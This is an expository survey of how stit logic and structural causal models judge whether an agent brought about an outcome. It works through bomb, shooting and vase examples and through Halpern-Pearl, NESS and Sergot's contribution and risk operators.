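# Combining causal models with stit logic to say when an agent brings something about

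## Two ways to say that someone brought something about

Lawyers, moral philosophers and computer scientists often have to decide whether an agent brought about an outcome, and logicians have given them two formal tools for this. One is *stit logic*, short for "seeing to it that", a family of modal logics (logics with operators, such as "necessarily", that apply to whole sentences) in which an agent brings something about when their choice guarantees it. Stit logic comes from the philosophy of action and has since spread to the study of multi-agent systems, in which several people or programs act at once. The other tool is the *structural causal model*, a set of variables joined by equations. To find out whether an action caused an outcome, one changes the action in the model, leaves the other equations alone and works out what would have followed. Halpern and Pearl (2001), in *Causes and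 Explanations*, trace structural equations back to the work of Sewall Wright in the 1920s, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* describes them as the most popular current way to connect causation with claims about what would have happened otherwise. The two tools often give different answers about who did what, and logicians have tried to join them since the 1990s.

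Two cases show the disagreement. In the first, a bomb has two buttons, either of which can detonate it alone. Paul presses one and Ruth presses the other at the same moment, and the bomb explodes. The second case comes from *Where Responsibility Takes You* (Canavotto 2020), a doctoral thesis on the logic of responsibility. Alice shoots Dan dead. Beth, a bystander, could have saved Dan by knocking Alice's arm, but she stands still, petrified with fear.

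Most people would say that Paul and Ruth each contributed to the explosion, and that Alice killed Dan. Standard stit logic yields only the first of these judgments, and the simplest causal test yields only the second.

### Choices on a branching tree

Belnap (1991), in *Backwards and Forwards in the Modal Logic of Agency*, found the idea of a logic of doing in Anselm of Canterbury, around 1100. He credited Brian Chellas with the first version, in 1969, to have an explicit semantics, meaning exact rules for when its sentences are true. Stit logic proper began with a 1988 paper by Nuel Belnap and Michael Perloff. The logic represents agents' choices on a tree of possible courses of events, much like the tree diagram of a game.

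The points of the tree are *moments*, and a relation $<$ orders them in time. No moment comes before itself, and if $m_1 < m_2$ and $m_2 < m_3$ then $m_1 < m_3$. Of any two moments in the past of a third, one comes before the other, so every moment has a single past, though its future may branch. A *history* is one complete path through the tree, and $H_m$ is the set of all histories that pass through $m$, which are the courses of events still possible at $m$.

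Because the future is open, a sentence such as "the bomb explodes next" has no truth value at a moment $m$ alone. It may be true on one history through $m$ and false on another. Stit logic therefore evaluates sentences at a pair $m/h$, a moment and a history that passes through it.

For each agent $i$ and moment $m$, the model has a partition $Ch_i^m$ that divides the histories in $H_m$ into non-overlapping groups. Each group is called a *choice cell* and contains the histories that one of the agent's choices leaves open. $Ch_i^m(h)$ denotes the cell that contains $h$, and so represents what agent $i$ does at $m/h$. In this model, to act is to rule out every history outside one's cell, which usually leaves many histories open. In Canavotto's example, a card player who picks up the ace of spades does not determine which card her opponent will take, or whether a neighbour will ring the doorbell.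 An agent with nothing to decide at $m$ has just one cell, the whole of $H_m$.

Two conditions constrain the cells. If two histories still run together at some moment later than $m$, they must lie in the same cell at $m$, since nobody can choose today between courses of events that part only tomorrow. The other condition is the *independence of agents*: every combination of the agents' simultaneous choices is possible. Formally, if a function $s$ picks one cell at $m$ for each agent in the set $Ag$ of all agents, then

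$$\bigcap_{i \in Ag} s(i) \neq \emptyset .$$

Standard stit logic assumes independence throughout, but Herzig, Lorini and Troquard (2018) point out in *Action theories* that this assumption suits choosing and trying better than succeeding.

Groups act through the joint choices of their members. The cell of a group $I$ is the intersection of its members' cells, $Ch_I^m(h) = \bigcap_{i \in I} Ch_i^m(h)$. Adding members never enlarges a cell, so a group has at least as much control over the future as any of its subgroups. The empty group's only cell is $H_m$, so it has no control.

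With these pieces in place, three operators have simple truth conditions:

$$m/h \models \Box\varphi \ \text{ iff } \ m/h' \models \varphi \text{ for every } h' \in H_m$$

$$m/h \models [I\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi \ \text{ iff } \ m/h' \models \varphi \text{ for every } h' \in Ch_I^m(h)$$

$$m/h \models [I\ \mathsf{dstit}]\varphi \ \text{ iff } \ m/h \models [I\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi \text{ and } m/h'' \not\models \varphi \text{ for some } h'' \in H_m$$

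The formula $\Box\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is *settled*, so it holds however things go from here. The operator $\mathsf{cstit}$, named after Chellas, expresses that the choice of the group $I$ guarantees $\varphi$. For a single agent, we write $i$ instead of $\{i\}$.

With Chellas's operator, each of us oddly sees to it that two and two make four, because whatever is settled holds on every history in every cell, and so $\Box\varphi$ implies $[i\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi$. The *deliberative* operator $\mathsf{dstit}$ avoids this by also requiring that $\varphi$ could have failed. Balbiani, Herzig and Troquard (2007) note in *Alternative axiomatics and complexity of deliberative STIT theories* that each operator can be defined from the other: $[i\ \mathsf{dstit}]\varphi$ is equivalent to $[i\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi \wedge \neg\Box\varphi$, and $[i\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi$ to $[i\ \mathsf{dstit}]\varphi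 \vee \Box\varphi$. Logicians tend to prefer Chellas's operator for proofs because it behaves like an ordinary necessity operator. The deliberative operator is the better candidate for questions about who did what, so it is the one to try on the two cases.

Each case needs one moment of choice, two agents with two options each, and four histories. In the tables below, each square is a history, each row is a choice cell of the first agent, and each column is a choice cell of the second.

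| | Ruth presses | Ruth holds off |
|---|---|---|
| Paul presses | explosion (actual) | explosion |
| Paul holds off | explosion | no explosion |

| | Beth stands still | Beth knocks the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Alice shoots | Dan dies (actual) | Dan lives |
| Alice holds fire | Dan lives | Dan lives |

Paul's cell is the top row of the first table. The bomb explodes in both squares of that row but not in every square elsewhere, so Paul sees to it that the bomb explodes. The same holds for Ruth, whose cell is the left-hand column. The logic allows two agents to each see to the same outcome at the same time.

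Alice's cell is the top row of the second table, which includes a square where Dan lives. Her choice does not guarantee his death, so she does not see to it that he dies. Beth does not see to it either, because Dan survives in the lower square of her column. Only Alice and Beth together see to it, because their joint cell is the single square at the top left, where Dan dies.

A finer table would not easily change the result for Alice, because the result follows from independence. Suppose that Alice had a choice that guaranteed Dan's death and Beth had one that guaranteed his survival. By independence, some history would lie in both cells, and on that history Dan would be both dead and alive. As Canavotto notes, an agent in standard stit logic can therefore see to only what no other agent can block. A causal reading of the stit operator is widespread, though one might reply that the operator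 was never meant to express causing. Sergot (2021), in the lecture slides *Actual Cause and Chancy Causation in stit*, lists "causes/is responsible for" as a common informal reading.

### Equations, interventions and three tests for causes

A causal model consists of variables and equations rather than a tree. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, defines it as a pair $M = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{F})$. The signature $\mathcal{S} = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R})$ lists the *exogenous* variables $\mathcal{U}$, whose values come from outside the model, and the *endogenous* variables $\mathcal{V}$, whose values come from the model's equations. It also gives the range $\mathcal{R}(X)$ of possible values for each variable $X$. $\mathcal{F}$ contains one equation for each endogenous variable, which determines its value from the values of other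 variables. Halpern considers only models without feedback, in which the endogenous variables can be ordered so that each depends only on exogenous variables and earlier endogenous ones. A *context* $\vec{u}$, which assigns values to the exogenous variables, then yields exactly one solution to the equations.

For the bomb, let $P$ and $R$ be 1 if Paul and Ruth press and 0 if they do not, and let $E$ be 1 if there is an explosion. The equations are

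$$P := U_P, \qquad R := U_R, \qquad E := \max(P, R),$$

and the context is $U_P = U_R = 1$. The exogenous variables stand for whatever led the two to press. For the shooting, let $S$ be 1 if Alice shoots, $K$ be 1 if Beth knocks her arm and $D$ be 1 if Dan dies. The equation for the death is $D := S \wedge \neg K$, and in the actual context $S = 1$ and $K = 0$.

An *intervention* on a model $M$ sets a variable $X$ to a value $x$ by replacing the equation for $X$ with $X = x$ and leaving the other equations alone. The resulting model is $M_{X \leftarrow x}$. The formula $[X \leftarrow x]\varphi$ is true in $M$ when $\varphi$ is true in $M_{X \leftarrow x}$ in the same context, so it means that $\varphi$ would have been true had $X$ been $x$. The equations run in one direction, from causes to effects, so stopping the explosion by other means would not make Paul's finger leave the button.

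Halpern and Pearl define causes using a model that already contains causal equations. The equations express general causal knowledge, such as the fact that lightning can start forest fires, and the definition of *actual cause* uses that knowledge to determine what caused a particular fire. Halpern and Pearl drew this distinction to answer the objection that their definition is circular. They did not aim to explain causation in non-causal terms.

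The simplest such definition is the *but-for test*, familiar from courtrooms: an action caused an outcome if the outcome would not have occurred without it. In Halpern's symbols, $X = x$ is a but-for cause of $\varphi$ in $(M, \vec{u})$ when

$$(M, \vec{u}) \models X = x \wedge \varphi \quad \text{and} \quad (M, \vec{u}) \models [X \leftarrow x']\neg\varphi \ \text{ for some } x'.$$

Setting $P$ to 0 leaves $R$ at 1, so $E$ is still 1. Paul's pressing therefore fails the test, and so does Ruth's, by the same reasoning. In the shooting, setting $S$ to 0 makes $D$ 0, so Alice's shot is a but-for cause of Dan's death. But setting $K$ to 1 also makes $D$ 0, so Beth's standing still is a but-for cause too.

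Versions of the test differ over how many alternatives must avert the outcome. Halpern's version requires only one alternative value that would have averted it, while Canavotto's requires that every alternative would have. The two versions coincide when each agent has two options. But if Alice has a third option, stabbing Dan, that would also have killed him, her shot passes Halpern's test because she could have done nothing, and fails Canavotto's because she could have stabbed him.

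Legal theorists have long known that the but-for test breaks down when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause. Richard Wright's *NESS test* was a response to this problem. The letters stand for "necessary element of a sufficient set": an action is a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the outcome. Paul's pressing is by itself such a set, so it passes, and so does Ruth's. Alice's shot does not suffice alone, given what Beth could do. Together with Beth's standing still it does suffice, and neither is dispensable, so both pass. Canavotto writes the test with names for action types, that is, repeatable kinds of action such as Alice's shooting. For a single agent $i$, one can restate it with the group operators given earlier:

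$$\bigvee_{J \ni i} \Big( [J\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi \ \wedge \bigwedge_{K \subsetneq J} \neg [K\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi \Big)$$

Some group $J$ that includes $i$ guarantees the outcome, and no smaller part of $J$ does. One of those smaller parts is the empty group, which guarantees only what is settled, so the formula excludes settled outcomes. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, formulated a counterpart for causal models, a NESS-style definition that uses structural equations, and gave conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern-Pearl definition of the time. Those conditions hold in all the examples Halpern and Pearl had discussed.

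That definition has gone through three versions. All are but-for tests carried out under special circumstances, and they differ in which circumstances they allow. The original version of 2001 allowed the modeller to set other variables to values they did not actually have. One could suppose that Ruth had not pressed, observe that Paul's button would then have made the difference, and conclude that Paul's pressing was a cause. An extra condition limited this freedom, but not enough. For example, if a bodyguard put an antidote into coffee that nobody had poisoned, the definition still counted the antidote as a cause of the drinker's survival.

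Halpern's *modified* definition of 2015 allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. A candidate cause $\vec{X} = \vec{x}$ may now be a conjunction of several variable settings, and it is an actual cause of $\varphi$ in $(M, \vec{u})$ if it meets three conditions:

- AC1: $(M, \vec{u}) \models \vec{X} = \vec{x}$ and $(M, \vec{u}) \models \varphi$. Both the cause and the outcome actually happened.
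- AC2: For some set $\vec{W}$ of endogenous variables, whose actual values are $\vec{w}$, and some alternative setting $\vec{x}'$ of the cause, the formula $[\vec{W} \leftarrow \vec{w}, \vec{X} \leftarrow \vec{x}']\neg\varphi$ is true in $(M, \vec{u})$. With the variables in $\vec{W}$ frozen as they actually were, changing the cause removes the outcome.
- AC3: $\vec{X}$ is minimal. No proper part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

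AC3 keeps irrelevant events out of a cause. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause. When $\vec{W}$ is empty, AC2 is the but-for condition. Halpern proves that every but-for cause is a cause under all three versions, so Alice's shot and Beth's standing still both qualify.

In the bomb example, by contrast, setting $P$ to 0 does not prevent the explosion, whether one leaves $R$ alone or holds it at its actual value of 1. Setting both $P$ and $R$ to 0 does prevent it, and both changes are needed. So the conjunction $P = 1 \wedge R = 1$ is the cause, and each pressing is only *part of a cause*. Halpern gets the same result for a forest fire that either lightning or a dropped match would have started. He suggests that what people ordinarily call causes often correspond to parts of causes. This loses something,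 since the earlier versions called each pressing a cause outright. But it lets Halpern distinguish a bomb that needs one button from a bomb that needs two, because when both are needed, each pressing is a cause on its own.

Freezing makes a difference if we change the wiring. Suppose that Paul's button also cuts the wire from Ruth's. Let $C$ be 1 if current arrives from Ruth's button, with $C := R \wedge \neg P$ and $E := P \vee C$. When both press, $C$ is 0. Paul's pressing is still not a but-for cause, because if he had not pressed, Ruth's current would have set off the bomb. But if we freeze $C$ at its actual value of 0, setting $P$ to 0 leaves the bomb intact. Paul's pressing is therefore now a cause, while Ruth's is not even part of one. Halpern makes the corresponding change to the forest fire example and welcomes the result, since a variable for the mechanism belongs in the model if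 we care how the outcome came about.

He also adds variables that record whether the fire came from the lightning alone, the match alone or both together, and then the lightning and the match each become a full cause. The verdict thus depends on the choice of variables, even when the people involved did the same things. Halpern regards this as an advantage, since the dispute is then about which model describes the situation best. "Part of a cause" is therefore a verdict only about the bare three-variable model of the bomb.

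### Why the verdicts cross

The results so far are these.

| | Sees to it (dstit) | But-for cause | NESS cause | Modified Halpern-Pearl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paul, for the explosion | yes | no | yes | part of a cause |
| Ruth, for the explosion | yes | no | yes | part of a cause |
| Alice, for Dan's death | no | yes | yes | cause |
| Beth, for Dan's death | no | yes | yes | cause |

Seeing to an outcome does not imply being a but-for cause of it, nor does being a but-for cause imply seeing to it. Paul and Ruth each see to the explosion without being but-for causes of it, and Alice is a but-for cause of a death that she does not see to.

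One can read the reason off the two square tables. To check whether Paul sees to the explosion, hold his choice fixed and run along his row, varying what Ruth does. To check whether he is a but-for cause, hold Ruth's choice fixed and run down the column, varying what he does. Stit varies the others, and the but-for test varies the agent. Written in choice cells, with Canavotto's version of the but-for test and with the outcome true on the actual history $h$, the contrast is between

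$$m/h' \models \varphi \ \text{ for every } h' \in Ch_i^m(h)$$

and

$$m/h' \models \neg\varphi \ \text{ for every } h' \in Ch_{Ag \setminus \{i\}}^m(h) \setminus Ch_i^m(h).$$

The first line covers the histories on which $i$ acts as before, and the second covers those on which everyone else acts as before but $i$ does not. The two sets of histories don't overlap, so what happens in one doesn't constrain what happens in the other.

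The disagreement in the shooting depends on whether the separate contributions are each sufficient or jointly necessary, not on Beth's passivity, although omissions do cause trouble for many theories of causation. If the bomb is rewired to explode only when both buttons are pressed, with $E := \min(P, R)$, the verdicts reverse. Each pressing is now a but-for cause, since either person could have prevented the explosion by holding off. But neither person sees to it that the bomb explodes, since the other might have held off. Canavotto has a similar case in which Alice and Carl push Dan over a cliff and neither push would have been enough alone.

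The deliberative operator and Halpern's but-for test agree for a lone agent in a world without chance. They can disagree only when the outcome also depends on someone or something else outside the agent's control. Without Ruth, suppose each of Paul's choices leaves just one history open. If he sees to the explosion, some history lacks it, and that history must belong to his other choice, so his pressing is a but-for cause. Conversely, if his pressing is a but-for cause, it guarantees the explosion and his other choice would have avoided it, so he sees to the explosion.

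Stit logic and the causal tests also disagree about groups. In the original bomb case, stit logic implies that Paul and Ruth together see to the explosion. Whether their joint action is a but-for cause depends on the version of the test. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) uses the term for any actual cause for which $\vec{W}$ can be empty. The two pressings together meet this definition, because there would have been no explosion if neither person had pressed. They fail Canavotto's version, because the pair had other joint options, such as Paul pressing alone, that would still have set off the bomb. The joint action is not a NESS cause either, since one pressing is already sufficient. Under the NESS test only the individual pressings are causes, and under Canavotto's but-for test neither the pair nor either member caused the explosion.

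Logicians tried requiring both a guarantee and a but-for dependence before stit logic existed. Belnap reports that in the early 1970s Stig Kanger and Risto Hilpinen each defined agency with a sufficient condition and a necessary one. Kanger's definition amounted to requiring that the agent's action ensures the outcome and that the outcome would not hold without it. This gives the wrong result in both cases here. Paul and Ruth fail the second requirement and Alice and Beth fail the first, so the definition implies that none of them brought about anything.

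Ingmar Pörn rejected that conjunction and weakened its second half to the claim that the outcome is "not independent" of the agent's action. Paul and Ruth might then count again as bringing about the explosion, provided that one may vary both their choices at once when looking for a situation without an explosion. Whether one may depends on what the comparison holds fixed. Belnap complained that nobody in this whole line of work had said clearly what the relations between situations were supposed to be. Alice would still not count as bringing about the outcome, because even with the weaker clause her shot does not guarantee it.

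One could instead accept anyone who passes either test. The NESS test nearly does this. An agent who sees to an outcome forms a minimal sufficient group of one, and so passes. A but-for cause also passes, provided that all the agents' choices together guarantee the outcome. Some minimal group then guarantees it, and the agent must belong to that group, because otherwise the others' choices would have guaranteed the outcome whatever the agent did. All four people in the table therefore pass the NESS test, so it does not distinguish Alice, who pulled the trigger, from Beth, who stood there. A jury would want to distinguish them, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition does not do so either.

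This impasse has led to three views about how to join the two tools. Sergot defines causation within stit logic itself, using only its operators and its branching tree. Canavotto holds that the logic needs a new relation that records when one action interferes with another. Kerkhove and colleagues start instead with a structural causal model and derive the agents' choices from it.

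## Defining contribution and risk inside stit logic

Sergot's proposal is the simplest of the three. Standard stit logic does not count Alice as seeing to Dan's death, but it does determine which groups guarantee his death. Sergot defines contributing using only such facts about groups. The definitions first cover outcomes that the agents' choices jointly guarantee, then outcomes that also depend on chance.

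From here on, $[G]\varphi$ is short for $[G\ \mathsf{cstit}]\varphi$ and means that the choices of the group $G$ guarantee $\varphi$. $\langle G\rangle\varphi$ is short for $\neg[G]\neg\varphi$ and means that the choices of $G$ leave $\varphi$ possible. The set $Ag \setminus G$ contains every agent outside $G$.

### Leaving out the bystanders

As they stand, the group operators hold even for groups that include agents who contribute nothing. If Paul's choice guarantees the explosion, so does the joint choice of Paul and any other agent, since adding members never enlarges a cell. *The logic of unwitting collective agency* (Sergot 2008) gives the example of a vase on a table with an agent at each end of the table. One agent lifts, the other does not, and the vase falls and breaks. Neither agent alone guarantees the breakage, but the pair does, and so does the pair together with a third agent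 who can affect neither the table nor the vase.

Belnap and Perloff (1993), in *In the realm of agents*, had already found a remedy, which they explained with characters from *The Three Musketeers*. Suppose that four friends raise some money between them, but that the choices of Athos, Porthos and Aramis were enough to guarantee it. Then d'Artagnan is *inessential* to the group of four. A group *strictly* sees to an outcome when it has no inessential members. This amounts to saying that the group sees to the outcome and no smaller part of it does:

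$$\Delta_G\varphi \ := \ [G\ \mathsf{dstit}]\varphi \ \wedge \bigwedge_{H \subsetneq G} \neg[H\ \mathsf{dstit}]\varphi$$

The second half of this formula denies that certain smaller groups did something, and Belnap and Perloff prove that such a denial can be part of what the larger group does. In the one-step models used here, this holds because each member's choice is the same on every history in the group's actual cell, and so is each subgroup's. A subgroup that fails to guarantee $\varphi$ on one of these histories therefore fails on all of them. The group's choice thus guarantees both the outcome and the absence of idle members.

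An agent who belongs to at least one group that strictly sees to $\varphi$ is a *contributor* to $\varphi$, and every other agent is a *mere bystander*. A single agent is a contributor exactly when the NESS formula given earlier holds for that agent, so Paul, Ruth, Alice and Beth are all contributors. The term "mere bystander" can mislead, because Beth is a contributor even though she merely stands by.

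Belnap and Perloff would call only mere bystanders "free riders". In one of their examples, Bois-Robert and the Marquis de Beautru each independently make sure that Cardinal Richelieu learns of a meeting between Buckingham and the Queen. Neither informer is a free rider, even though either one alone would have been enough.

An agent can contribute to an outcome without being able to bring it about alone. Sergot describes a bomb that explodes if any two of three people press their buttons, and all three press. Each of the three pairs strictly sees to the explosion, although the trio does not, and all three people are contributors.

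The 2016 British referendum on leaving the European Union has the same structure on a larger scale. A group guarantees a Leave victory if Leave would have won even if everyone outside the group had voted Remain. Abstainers help form such a group because each abstention rules out one Remain vote. Sergot therefore counts abstainers as contributors along with Leave voters. The definition ignores what anyone wanted or foresaw, and Sergot calls this kind of agency "unwitting".

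In 2008 Sergot considered and rejected an extra condition on the definition, that the agents outside the group must not also guarantee the outcome. The test case was a spring-loaded door that any two people can hold shut. When three people push, each pair meets the condition, because the third person could not hold the door alone. When four people push, no pair meets it, because the other two could hold the door. Adding a helper would therefore leave nobody responsible for keeping the door shut. Under strict stit, every pair keeps the door shut in both cases.

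### Groups whose absence would matter

Strict stit looks for groups that are large enough to guarantee the outcome. One can also look for groups without which the remaining agents would not guarantee it. Sergot's *necessary-element operator* does this. It applies to $G$ when all the agents together guarantee $\varphi$ but the agents outside $G$ do not:

$$\mathsf{Ness}_G\,\varphi \ := \ [Ag]\varphi \wedge \neg[Ag \setminus G]\varphi$$

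Larger groups satisfy this condition more easily, so the smallest groups are again the interesting ones. For the two-button bomb, the only minimal necessary group is Paul and Ruth together, because if just one of them is set aside, the other's press is still enough to set off the bomb.

Lorini and Schwarzentruber proposed a closely related condition. As *Knowledge and Blameworthiness* (2018) describes it, an outcome depends counterfactually on a coalition's actions if the outcome is true and the other agents had no strategy to force it. Sergot requires all the agents together to guarantee the outcome, whereas this condition requires only that it be true. The difference doesn't matter in a game whose players jointly determine everything that happens. But if the weather can vary by itself, the weaker requirement would make rain depend on everybody's actions, since nobody can force it to rain.

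Sergot's two definitions pick out the same agents for any outcome that all the agents together guarantee and that was not already settled. An agent belongs to some minimal necessary group for such an outcome exactly when the agent is a contributor to it. The proof uses only the fact that a group guarantees whatever its subgroups guarantee.

Suppose $i$ belongs to a group $S$ that strictly sees to $\varphi$. Let $T$ consist of $i$ and everyone outside $S$. The agents outside $T$ are the members of $S$ other than $i$, and they do not guarantee $\varphi$, so $T$ is necessary. $T$ therefore contains a minimal necessary group, and that group must include $i$, because otherwise all of $S$ would lie outside it and would guarantee $\varphi$.

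Conversely, suppose that $i$ belongs to a minimal necessary group $N$. The agents outside $N$ do not guarantee $\varphi$, but they do once $i$ joins them, because $N$ without $i$ is not necessary. So any smallest group that guarantees $\varphi$, drawn from $i$ and the agents outside $N$, must contain $i$.

In another of Sergot's examples, two officers and two technicians have buttons for a bomb. Officer $p$ can work with either technician, $s$ or $t$, while officer $q$ can work only with $s$. The bomb explodes if an officer and a technician she can work with press their buttons at the same time. The table covers every combination of presses that sets it off.

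| Who presses | Smallest groups that guarantee the explosion | Smallest necessary groups | Contributors |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p, s$ | $\{p,s\}$ | $\{p\}$, $\{s\}$ | $p, s$ |
| $p, t$ | $\{p,t\}$ | $\{p\}$, $\{t\}$ | $p, t$ |
| $q, s$ | $\{q,s\}$ | $\{q\}$, $\{s\}$ | $q, s$ |
| $p, q, s$ | $\{p,s\}$, $\{q,s\}$ | $\{p,q\}$, $\{s\}$ | $p, q, s$ |
| $p, q, t$ | $\{p,t\}$ | $\{p\}$, $\{t\}$ | $p, t$ |
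| $p, s, t$ | $\{p,s\}$, $\{p,t\}$ | $\{p\}$, $\{s,t\}$ | $p, s, t$ |
| $q, s, t$ | $\{q,s\}$ | $\{q\}$, $\{s\}$ | $q, s$ |
| $p, q, s, t$ | $\{p,s\}$, $\{p,t\}$, $\{q,s\}$ | $\{p,q\}$, $\{p,s\}$, $\{s,t\}$ | $p, q, s, t$ |

When $p$, $q$ and $t$ press, officer $q$ is a bystander even though she pressed her button, because her only technician did not press. When $p$, $q$ and $s$ press, either officer could have refrained without changing the outcome, but nobody could have replaced $s$, so $s$ alone forms a necessary group.

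A necessary group with one member is a but-for cause in Halpern's sense, at least where chance plays no part. The other agents' choices allow a history without the explosion. Everyone's actual choices together guarantee the explosion, so the one agent must have acted differently on that history. A one-member group that strictly sees to an outcome is an agent who sees to it in the deliberative sense. So the two tests that gave different results for Paul and Alice are the one-member cases of Sergot's two definitions. The definitions pick out different groups, but those groups contain the same people overall.

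The necessary groups also help to express sole agency. Sergot proved in 2008 that at most one group can guarantee an outcome and have only members who are individually necessary for it. The pair at the table is such a group, but there is none in the door example, because any one of the three people pushing could have walked away without changing the outcome.

The match with causal models extends beyond but-for causes. In a causal model with one variable for each agent's action and one for the outcome, where no action depends on another, the minimal necessary groups are exactly the groups whose actions form a cause under Halpern's modified definition. Both definitions pick out minimal sets of actions that could be changed to remove the outcome while all other actions stay the same. For models this simple, stit operators can express everything that equations and interventions contribute.

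The definitions disagree when the mechanism matters. If Paul's button also cuts the wire from Ruth's, the modified definition no longer counts Ruth's pressing. Sergot's definitions still count Ruth as a contributor, because the explosion occurs in the same three squares of the choice table.

### Outcomes that nobody guarantees

Under the definitions so far, an outcome that the agents' joint choices leave to chance has no contributors. Sergot gives the example of someone who throws a vase out of a window. The vase breaks, but it might have survived. No group guaranteed the breakage, so nobody counts as contributing to it, even though the thrower plainly broke the vase.

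Sergot works towards a remedy using the example of a vase that rain would ruin. Agents $a$ and $b$ can each carry the vase out of the house. Agent $a$ does so, it rains, and the vase gets wet. The model has six histories.

| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| $a$ carries the vase out | wet (actual) | dry |
| $b$ carries the vase out | wet | dry |
| Nobody carries it out | dry | dry |

Agent $a$ sees to it that the vase is outside but not that it gets wet. We cannot hold $a$ responsible for the wetting on the grounds that the vase would have stayed dry had $a$ acted differently, because $b$ might have carried it out instead. Weakening "would" to "might", an option that Sergot finds in Pörn's work, goes too far, because it might not have rained had $a$ acted differently, and nobody would hold $a$ responsible for the rain.

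Another idea is to require that $a$ could have prevented the outcome. *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games* (2023) defines an agent as having *counterfactual responsibility* for a statement if the statement is true in the outcome and the agent had a strategy that could prevent it. Under this definition, $a$ is not responsible in the vase example, because no choice of $a$'s would guarantee a dry vase whatever $b$ did. The order of decisions matters. If $b$ had already decided to leave the vase alone when $a$'s turn came, $a$ could have kept it dry by leaving it alone too.

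Sergot obtains a similar effect for simultaneous choices by holding the other agents' choices fixed:

$$\mathsf{Could}_G\,\varphi \ := \ \langle Ag \setminus G\rangle[Ag]\varphi$$

In words, there is a history on which everyone outside $G$ chooses as they actually do and the choices of all the agents guarantee $\varphi$. A group $G$ has one kind of responsibility for $\varphi$ if $\varphi$ is true, $\mathsf{Could}_G\,\neg\varphi$ holds, and $\mathsf{Could}_H\,\neg\varphi$ fails for every proper subset $H$ of $G$.

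In the vase example, if $b$'s choice is fixed as leaving the vase alone, $a$ can keep it dry in any weather by leaving it alone too, so $a$ could have ensured a different outcome. Agent $b$ could not, because once $a$ carries the vase out, whether it stays dry depends only on the weather. Nobody is responsible for the rain, since no combination of choices guarantees fine weather.

### Seeing to a risk

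One can also say what is wrong with $a$'s conduct without mentioning alternatives for $a$. By carrying the vase out, $a$ made sure that it might get wet. Sergot's *chancy stit operator* expresses this:

$$[G\ \mathsf{dstit}^{\varepsilon}]\varphi \ := \ \varphi \wedge [G\ \mathsf{dstit}]\langle Ag\rangle\varphi$$

The formula $\langle Ag\rangle\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is possible given what all the agents do, so it describes a risk of $\varphi$. The whole formula means that $\varphi$ happens and that $G$ saw to the risk of it. Equivalently, $\varphi$ happens, and the agents could together have ensured that it would not, but not with $G$ acting as it did. As with strict stit, the groups of interest are the smallest ones.

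Sergot's faulty bomb illustrates both operators. It may explode if $a$ and $b$ both press, or if $c$ presses, whatever the others do, but it cannot explode otherwise. The table covers the cases in which it explodes.

| Who presses | Smallest groups that could have ensured no explosion | Smallest groups that saw to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| $a, b, c$ | $\{a,c\}$, $\{b,c\}$ | $\{a,b\}$, $\{c\}$ |
| $a, b$ | $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ | $\{a,b\}$ |
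| $a, c$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{c\}$ |
| $b, c$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{c\}$ |
| $c$ | $\{c\}$ | $\{c\}$ |

When only $a$ and $c$ press, $a$ appears in neither column, because $a$'s button does nothing without $b$'s. In every row the two columns contain the same agents. To see why, rewrite the first operator:

$$\mathsf{Could}_G\,\neg\varphi \ = \ \langle Ag \setminus G\rangle[Ag]\neg\varphi \ \leftrightarrow \ \neg[Ag \setminus G]\langle Ag\rangle\varphi$$

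The right-hand side is the second half of $\mathsf{Ness}_G\,\langle Ag\rangle\varphi$. The first half, $[Ag]\langle Ag\rangle\varphi$, holds whenever $\varphi$ is true. So if $\varphi$ is true, a group could have ensured otherwise exactly when it was a necessary element of the risk. The earlier proof then applies with $\langle Ag\rangle\varphi$ in place of $\varphi$, so the minimal groups of each kind have the same members overall.

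When the "could" and necessary-element operators are applied to the outcome itself, and all the agents together guarantee $\varphi$, $\mathsf{Could}_G\,\neg\varphi$ implies $\mathsf{Ness}_G\,\varphi$, but the converse can fail. Suppose only $a$ presses the faulty bomb's button, so the bomb cannot explode. Agents $b$ and $c$ together guarantee that there is no explosion by not pressing, and each is a necessary element of that outcome. But neither could have ensured an explosion, because the most anyone can do with this bomb is risk one.

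In a firing squad of eight, the groups that see to an outcome depend on the facts about the bullets, but no shooter is a bystander in these three cases. If every shot is certain to kill, each shooter alone sees to the death. If killing takes three shots, each group of three does. If any shot might have failed to kill but all of them happened to be fatal, each shooter alone sees to the risk, while only all eight together could have ensured that the victim survived.

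The size of a risk makes no difference to these operators. They treat carrying the vase out under black clouds the same as carrying it out under a blue sky, as long as rain is possible in both cases. Belnap and Perloff suggested combining stit with a separate expression for probability. In their example, Aramis does not guarantee that Lord de Winter learns of Milady's crimes, but he does guarantee that this is highly probable. The chancy stit operator has the same form, with mere possibility in place of high probability. Belnap and Perloff left the details for later, partly because they doubted that the outcomes of a moment have objective probabilities, since a moment covers the whole world at once.

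Sergot's definitions also assume that the other agents' choices would have stayed the same had $G$ chosen differently. Otherwise, holding those choices fixed is not a fair comparison. This assumption is not quite the independence condition of stit logic, which the proofs above do not use and the vase model violates, since no history has both agents carrying the vase out. Sergot concludes that the chancy operators express what we want if the agents' actions at the moment in question are causally independent of one another. The independence condition of stit logic rules out cases where one agent reacts to another at the same moment. Dropping the condition admits these cases, but the tree then shows only which combinations of choices are possible. It does not show, for example, whether a scream made someone jump or the jump made someone scream.

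## Defining causes and counterfactuals on a branching tree

If the scream comes a moment before the jump, the jump did not cause it. Several philosophers have tried to build a theory of causation from such temporal ordering and from which histories are still open at each moment. On this view, stit logic's tree needs little or no addition to represent causation.

Georg Henrik von Wright made an early attempt in *Explanation and Understanding* (1971), which represents the world's possible developments as a branching diagram of successive states. An earlier state is sufficient for a later one if every path through the earlier state reaches the later one, and necessary if every path to the later state passes through the earlier one.

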